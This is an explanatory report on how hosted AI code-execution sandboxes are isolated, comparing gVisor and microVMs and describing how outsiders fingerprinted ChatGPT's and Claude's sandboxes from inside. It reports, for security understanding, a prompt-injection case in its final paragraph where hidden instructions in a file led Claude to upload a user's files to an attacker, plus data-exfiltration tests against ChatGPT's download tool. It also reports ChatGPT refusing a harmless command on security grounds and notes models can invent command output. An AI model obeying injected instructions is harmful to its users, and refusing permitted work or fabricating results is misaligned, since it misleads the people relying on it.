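A provider can avoid nesting by renting whole physical machines, but these cost more and need many sandboxes to fill them. Northflank, a cloud platform, mainly uses microVMs with Cloud Hypervisor, but uses gVisor where nested virtualization isn't available or where it considers gVisor's isolation sufficient.

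## What the main hosted services run

A customer of a hosted code interpreter usually can't choose between gVisor and a microVM, and often can't find out which one the provider uses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their tools' memory limits and session lengths, but neither company names the isolation software in its tool's documentation.

### Four services compared

In this table, "published" means the provider has stated the fact, "inferred" means outsiders worked it out from tests or from a related product, and "unknown" means neither kind of evidence settles it. ChatGPT has its own column because it may use a different system from the tool OpenAI sells to developers through its API.

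| | OpenAI's Code Interpreter (API) | ChatGPT | Anthropic's code execution tool (API) | Google's Cloud Run sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation software | Unknown, though OpenAI calls the container a virtual machine | gVisor (inferred) | gVisor (inferred) | gVisor (inferred) |
| How code arrives | The model calls a Python tool (published) | The model runs Python or Bash (inferred) | The model runs Bash commands and edits files (published) | The developer's program runs a `sandbox` command (published) |
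| Network | Off, or limited to domains the customer lists (published) | Off, except for package downloads through a proxy (inferred) | Off (published) | Off unless the developer turns it on (published) |
| Session length | Ends after 20 minutes without use (published) | Unknown | Up to 30 days (published) | Ends with the run (published) |
| Memory | 1 GB by default, up to 64 GB (published) | 4 GiB (inferred) | 5 GiB (published) | Unknown |

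The table leaves out three comparable services: Microsoft's Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and the code execution tool in Google's Gemini API.

All four services can run the line that reads sales.csv. `pip install statsforecast` fails with Anthropic's tool but should work in ChatGPT. With the other two, whether it works depends on the customer's network settings. OpenAI's API reference lists two network modes, "disabled" and "allowlist". A customer who needs a particular mode should set it in the request instead of relying on the default.

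With Anthropic's tool, Claude normally writes a Python program to a file and runs it with a Bash command, so the table called `data` disappears when the program ends. The Python process stays alive between calls only with programmatic tool calling, a mode that lets code in the sandbox call the customer's other tools. In this mode, each piece of code has 90 seconds to finish. The newest version of the tool runs on the same software as the previous one, but its description includes this limit, so the model can split up a long calculation before it fails.

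Anthropic saves a checkpoint of a session after about five idle minutes and restores it when the next request arrives. According to OpenAI, any operation on a container, even a request for its details, restarts its 20-minute idle timer, so an application can keep a session open while the user reads the answer.

Google's sandboxes are for developers who already run an application on Cloud Run, its container hosting service. The application saves the model's code to a file and starts a sandbox with an ordinary command. @IT reports that Google started, ran and stopped 1,000 sandboxes in a test, with an average response time of 500 milliseconds. Code in the sandbox can't read the application's environment variables or contact the metadata server, but it can read the surrounding container's files, including any keys stored in them.

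The evidence about isolation software is weaker than the rest. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that claude.ai, the company's chat service, runs code in a gVisor container on isolated infrastructure. The API tool does a similar job and probably uses the same system, but the paper's statement covers only claude.ai. gVisor's list of users includes Cloud Run but has no separate entry for the new sandboxes.

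Modal and E2B sell sandboxes to developers who build their own code interpreters. Modal has said publicly that it uses gVisor, and Belotti, one of its engineers, says it chose gVisor for security. Vaughan (2026), summarising a security comparison of five sandbox products, lists E2B under Firecracker microVMs and Daytona under runc. Products sold for the same purpose therefore range from ordinary containers to microVMs, so buyers have to check which one a product uses.

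### Identifying a runtime from inside

Anyone who can run code in a sandbox can look for signs of the software around it, and a code interpreter will usually help. In *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*, cw00h (2025) examined Anthropic's hosted coding agent by asking Claude to run system commands. cw00h found a mention of gVisor in the kernel log and a `.dockerenv` file, which Docker normally creates in its containers. The file is weak evidence about isolation, because Docker can start a container with either runc or gVisor's runsc.

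Three tests help to tell the designs apart:

| Test | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the kernel log with `dmesg` | Usually a permission error | A short invented log | The guest kernel's own log, if the account may read it |
| Print the Linux version with `uname` | The host's version | A version the Sentry supplies | The guest kernel's version |
| Ask the processor for the hypervisor's name | The node's hypervisor, if the node is a virtual machine | The same | The hypervisor that runs the microVM |

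The Linux version reported under gVisor is easy to misread because it doesn't come from the host. The Sentry has to return a plausible version because programs sometimes check it before they use a feature.

OpenAI has used this as a test. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quotes the rules of the company's programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. Running code inside the Python sandbox earned nothing, because that is what the product is for. Anyone who claimed to have run code outside it had to include the output of `uname -a`, and OpenAI warned that a line like this meant they were still inside:

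```
Linux [sandbox name] 4.4.0 #1 SMP Sun Jan 10 15:06:54 PST 2016
```

gVisor returned kernel version 4.4.0 on every host, whether the node had all the latest security fixes or was years behind. That version makes it look as if nobody has updated the kernel since January 2016, which would leave it open to Dirty Cow and many later attacks. The rules didn't name gVisor, but they come close to officially confirming that OpenAI's code interpreter used it in 2024.

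### Inspecting ChatGPT in June 2026

pncnmnp (2026), in *Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, describes a more detailed inspection, published on 8 June 2026. The blogger used a paid ChatGPT Plus account and asked the model to run commands and small C programs.

`dmesg` returned a log that began with "Starting gVisor..." and later included "Rewriting operating system in Javascript...". pncnmnp traced these messages to the gVisor source code that generates them. Another provider could copy them but would have no obvious reason to. An error message from a later test, described below, also contained the name of one of gVisor's internal functions. Together, these findings strongly suggest that the sandbox ran under gVisor.

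Other values need more care, because gVisor invents some and takes others from the hardware or the operator's settings:

| What the sandbox reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| A processor cache of 8,192 KB | gVisor's developers chose it, and it is the same on every machine |
| A processor model name of "unknown" | Fixed text in gVisor |
| The processor's maker, family and model number | The processor, though a hypervisor can change them |
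| 56 processors | Either a setting or gVisor's own count of the processors available to it |
| 4 GiB of memory | Probably the container's memory limit, which runsc passes to the Sentry |

#### The Microsoft signature

Programs can learn about a processor by executing the CPUID instruction. This isn't a system call, so pncnmnp's program could use it without going through the Sentry. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor intercepts the instruction and can change the results. By convention it also returns its own name, which in this case was "Microsoft Hv", meaning Microsoft's Hyper-V.

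Azure runs on Hyper-V, so the result makes Azure likely but doesn't prove it. Other companies run Hyper-V in their own data centres, and some other hypervisors can return the same name to make Windows run better.

Tests of ChatGPT's sandboxes a few hours apart showed two different processor models, from families that Intel introduced in 2014 and 2019. The sandboxes therefore seem to run on a mix of machines, unless the hypervisor was misreporting the processor models.

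#### 56 processors, of which about four are usable

To find out how much computing power the sandbox really had, pncnmnp timed a simple loop in one thread and then ran copies of it in several threads at once. If every thread had its own processor, the total time would stay the same. The number of processors in effective use is:

effective processors = (time for one thread × number of threads) ÷ time for all threads

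| Threads | Time | Effective processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 s | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.94 s | 3.9 |
| 8 | 2.02 s | 3.6 |
| 56 | 14.82 s | 3.5 |

Four threads took almost no longer than one, but eight took more than twice as long. pncnmnp got similar results on several days, which fits a fixed quota of about four processors better than a temporarily busy machine. Many numerical libraries start one thread for each processor they detect, so in this sandbox they would start 56 threads and finish no sooner than with four.

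It is unclear where the number 56 comes from. OpenAI may have set it, or gVisor may have counted the processors of a large virtual machine. The second explanation seems to require 56 processors, but the CPUID program detected a group of only 32, and pncnmnp never found the other 24.

#### Running out of memory

The last program requested memory in 64 MiB pieces and wrote to each one so that the host had to supply it. It stopped after 3,520 MiB. A separate check had shown about 700 MiB already in use, so the result fits the reported limit of 4 GiB. The sandbox then came back without the program, its log or the other files the test had created.

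In an ordinary container, running out of memory usually kills one large process and leaves the files intact. Here, the Sentry itself had probably died, which would end every program in the sandbox. The evidence is an error message showing that a call to `containerManager.WaitPID` had ended unexpectedly. runsc uses that function to get information about a process from the Sentry. If the files were in gVisor's overlay, their directory tree was in the Sentry's memory and was lost too.

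ChatGPT did not identify what had happened. It ran the same program again and lost the sandbox a second time. A user with hours of work in a session should download the results before trying a large calculation.

### Earlier signs of Jupyter and Kubernetes

ChatGPT's sandbox was smaller and simpler two years earlier. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) lists its running processes in June 2024 as three IPython kernels and a small web server. The server accepted files, started and stopped Jupyter kernels, and passed messages to them over a WebSocket. It ran inside the sandbox, as in one of the arrangements described earlier.

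The server ran under the same account as the model's code, so the author could ask ChatGPT to print the server's source code. The author also tried to replace the server with a modified version, but each attempt to restart it reset the whole environment and removed the changes.

In 2024, the sandbox had 1 GB of memory and no working outside connections. Its environment variables pointed to Kubernetes and its DNS settings to Azure, so it was probably a Kubernetes pod on Azure. This is much weaker evidence about the current system, since the memory limit has quadrupled.

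By January 2026, ChatGPT could run Bash commands directly and install packages. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that the sandbox still couldn't make ordinary outside connections. Environment variables directed pip and npm, the Python and JavaScript package installers, to an internal OpenAI server that supplied the packages, and also contained a user name and password for that server. The user name, "reader", suggests an account that can only download, but any code in the sandbox could read the password.

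ChatGPT also had a separate tool for downloading files from the web into the sandbox. Willison used it to fetch a file from a server that logged requests, and the request came from an Azure address in Iowa. That shows where the download tool ran, which may not be where the sandbox ran.

To test whether the tool could leak data, Willison then asked ChatGPT to build a web address containing extra text and download it. The tool blocked the download because the address hadn't already appeared in the conversation. A different web tool accepted a short address built this way but blocked a longer one that contained earlier prompts. These tests were brief, and Willison notes that a determined security researcher might get further.

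### What these clues can't settle

No test from inside the sandbox can establish how OpenAI distributes pods and customers across machines. The hypervisor signature shows that the sandbox runs on top of a virtual machine at some level, but that machine could hold one sandbox or hundreds. The sandbox reports 56 processors but can use only four, which suggests that many sandboxes share a large machine. pncnmnp mentions a commenter, apparently a former OpenAI employee, who confirmed that containers share processors. Neither clue shows whether sandboxes on the same machine belong to different customers, or what else separates them.

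OpenAI's public statements don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes Kubernetes clusters that block outgoing traffic by default and use gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks". Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that these clusters run on Azure. But OpenAI uses these clusters for research, and ChatGPT's sandboxes may be separate. gVisor's list of users gives code execution as an example of a higher-risk task, but it repeats OpenAI's phrase, so it probably relies on OpenAI's post and adds little independent evidence.

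OpenAI may also have changed the runtime since June. In a talk on 1 July 2026, *From fork() to Fleet*, OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) argued that AI agents need microVMs because models are getting better at finding and combining flaws. The Stack, a technology news site, described microVMs as OpenAI's own approach, but Bhardwaj presented a general design and advice for start-ups, and didn't identify what ChatGPT uses. The preference isn't new either, since Bhardwaj developed Arrakis, an open-source microVM sandbox, before joining OpenAI. Anyone with an account can check for a change by running `dmesg` again, because a microVM would normally have an ordinary Linux log.

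### Why the model's own description is weak evidence

Asking the model what it runs on is not a reliable substitute for these tests, because a model can observe its sandbox only by running commands and reading the results. Otherwise, it answers from its training data, which may be older than the sandbox, and from the provider's instructions, which are there to guide its behaviour.

In 2024, ChatGPT sometimes refused to run `whoami`, which prints the name of the current account, and cited security reasons, but it would run the same command in a new chat. In a 2023 comment on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a developer who had helped build the feature said that many such apparent security measures were unwanted behaviour, and that others were there to stop the model from damaging its own workspace. The developer added that OpenAI didn't intend either the model or the Python interpreter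 to be a security boundary.

The same developer disclosed that each user had one sandbox at the time, so files from one chat could appear in another chat by the same user. This contradicted ChatGPT's own description of its sessions as separate. By June 2024, a test with two simultaneous chats no longer found shared files.

A model can also invent a command's output, so Willison recommends checking ChatGPT's activity panel, which shows the commands that actually ran. A record from outside the sandbox is better evidence. Willison's own server logged the download request, and neither the model nor code in the sandbox could have made up that log entry.

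### Which responsibilities stay with the customer

The provider of a hosted service does much of the work described in the earlier sections, which a team running its own cluster has to do itself.

| Task | With a hosted service | On your own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Update the host kernel and gVisor | Provider | You, unless a managed service does it |
| Separate one company's code from another's | Provider | You, if you serve several companies |
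| Separate your own users from each other | You | You |
| Enforce network rules | Provider | You |
| Decide which sites the code may contact | You, if the service offers a choice | You |
| Decide which files and keys the code receives | You | You |
| Limit memory, processor time and session length | Provider, within the options you choose | You |
| Save results and delete old data | Shared | You |
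| Check the code's output before acting on it | You | You |

Developers can easily overlook the need to separate their app's users from each other. Anthropic's tool restricts each container to one workspace, a division of the customer's account, but all of an app's users may share that workspace. Each request gets a new container unless the app supplies the identifier of an existing one. If a bug makes a sales-analysis app supply the wrong identifier, one user's code can open another user's sales.csv. Anthropic can't detect the mistake because both requests come from the same customer.

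Files that the code saves to Anthropic's separate file store remain after the container expires, until the customer deletes them. OpenAI can't recover an expired container, so it advises customers to keep their own copies of anything they need.

A hosted sandbox doesn't protect the customer's other tools. If an app also gives Claude a Bash tool that runs on the customer's own server, Claude may run a command in the wrong environment. A command that deletes temporary files is harmless in Anthropic's sandbox but could be destructive on the server. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools turn on code execution automatically, so a customer can end up with two environments without asking for the second. Anthropic recommends explaining the difference between them in the model's instructions. Sandboxing the customer's own tool as well is safer, because Claude may still make the mistake.

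Running its own cluster gives an organisation control over where its data goes, which software the sandbox contains and how strong the isolation is. It also makes the organisation responsible for mistakes such as a missing `runtimeClassName` or a network policy that nothing enforces. Google's managed version of Agent Sandbox, which Royal and Hockin announced in May 2026 as ready for general use, takes over part of the work of running the cluster.

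Anthropic's experience suggests that the custom parts of such a system need the most scrutiny. The company reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed. The proxy was part of Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on its list of approved addresses. Anthropic's new proxy also rejects requests whose credentials don't belong to that session.
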